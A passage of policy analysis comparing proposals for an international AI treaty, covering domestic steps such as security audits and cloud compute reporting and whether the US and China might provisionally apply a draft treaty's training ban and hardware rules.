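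Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty, but they list measures that governments could introduce first under their own laws. Governments could require audits of AI companies' security and risk management, and make cloud providers identify their customers and report how much compute those customers use. These steps need no foreign ratification and would make compliance with a later treaty easier to check. Scher and colleagues also address delay through their staged approach, although they admit that the political will for the full agreement does not exist.

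The MIRI draft has no clause on provisional application, but the United States and China could agree to observe the training ban from the day they signed, which would cover part of the wait for the treaty to take effect. Either could easily end the arrangement, so neither would risk much. They would probably be more reluctant to apply the hardware rules provisionally, since a government that had revealed where its chips were could not take the information back if the other country then refused to ratify.
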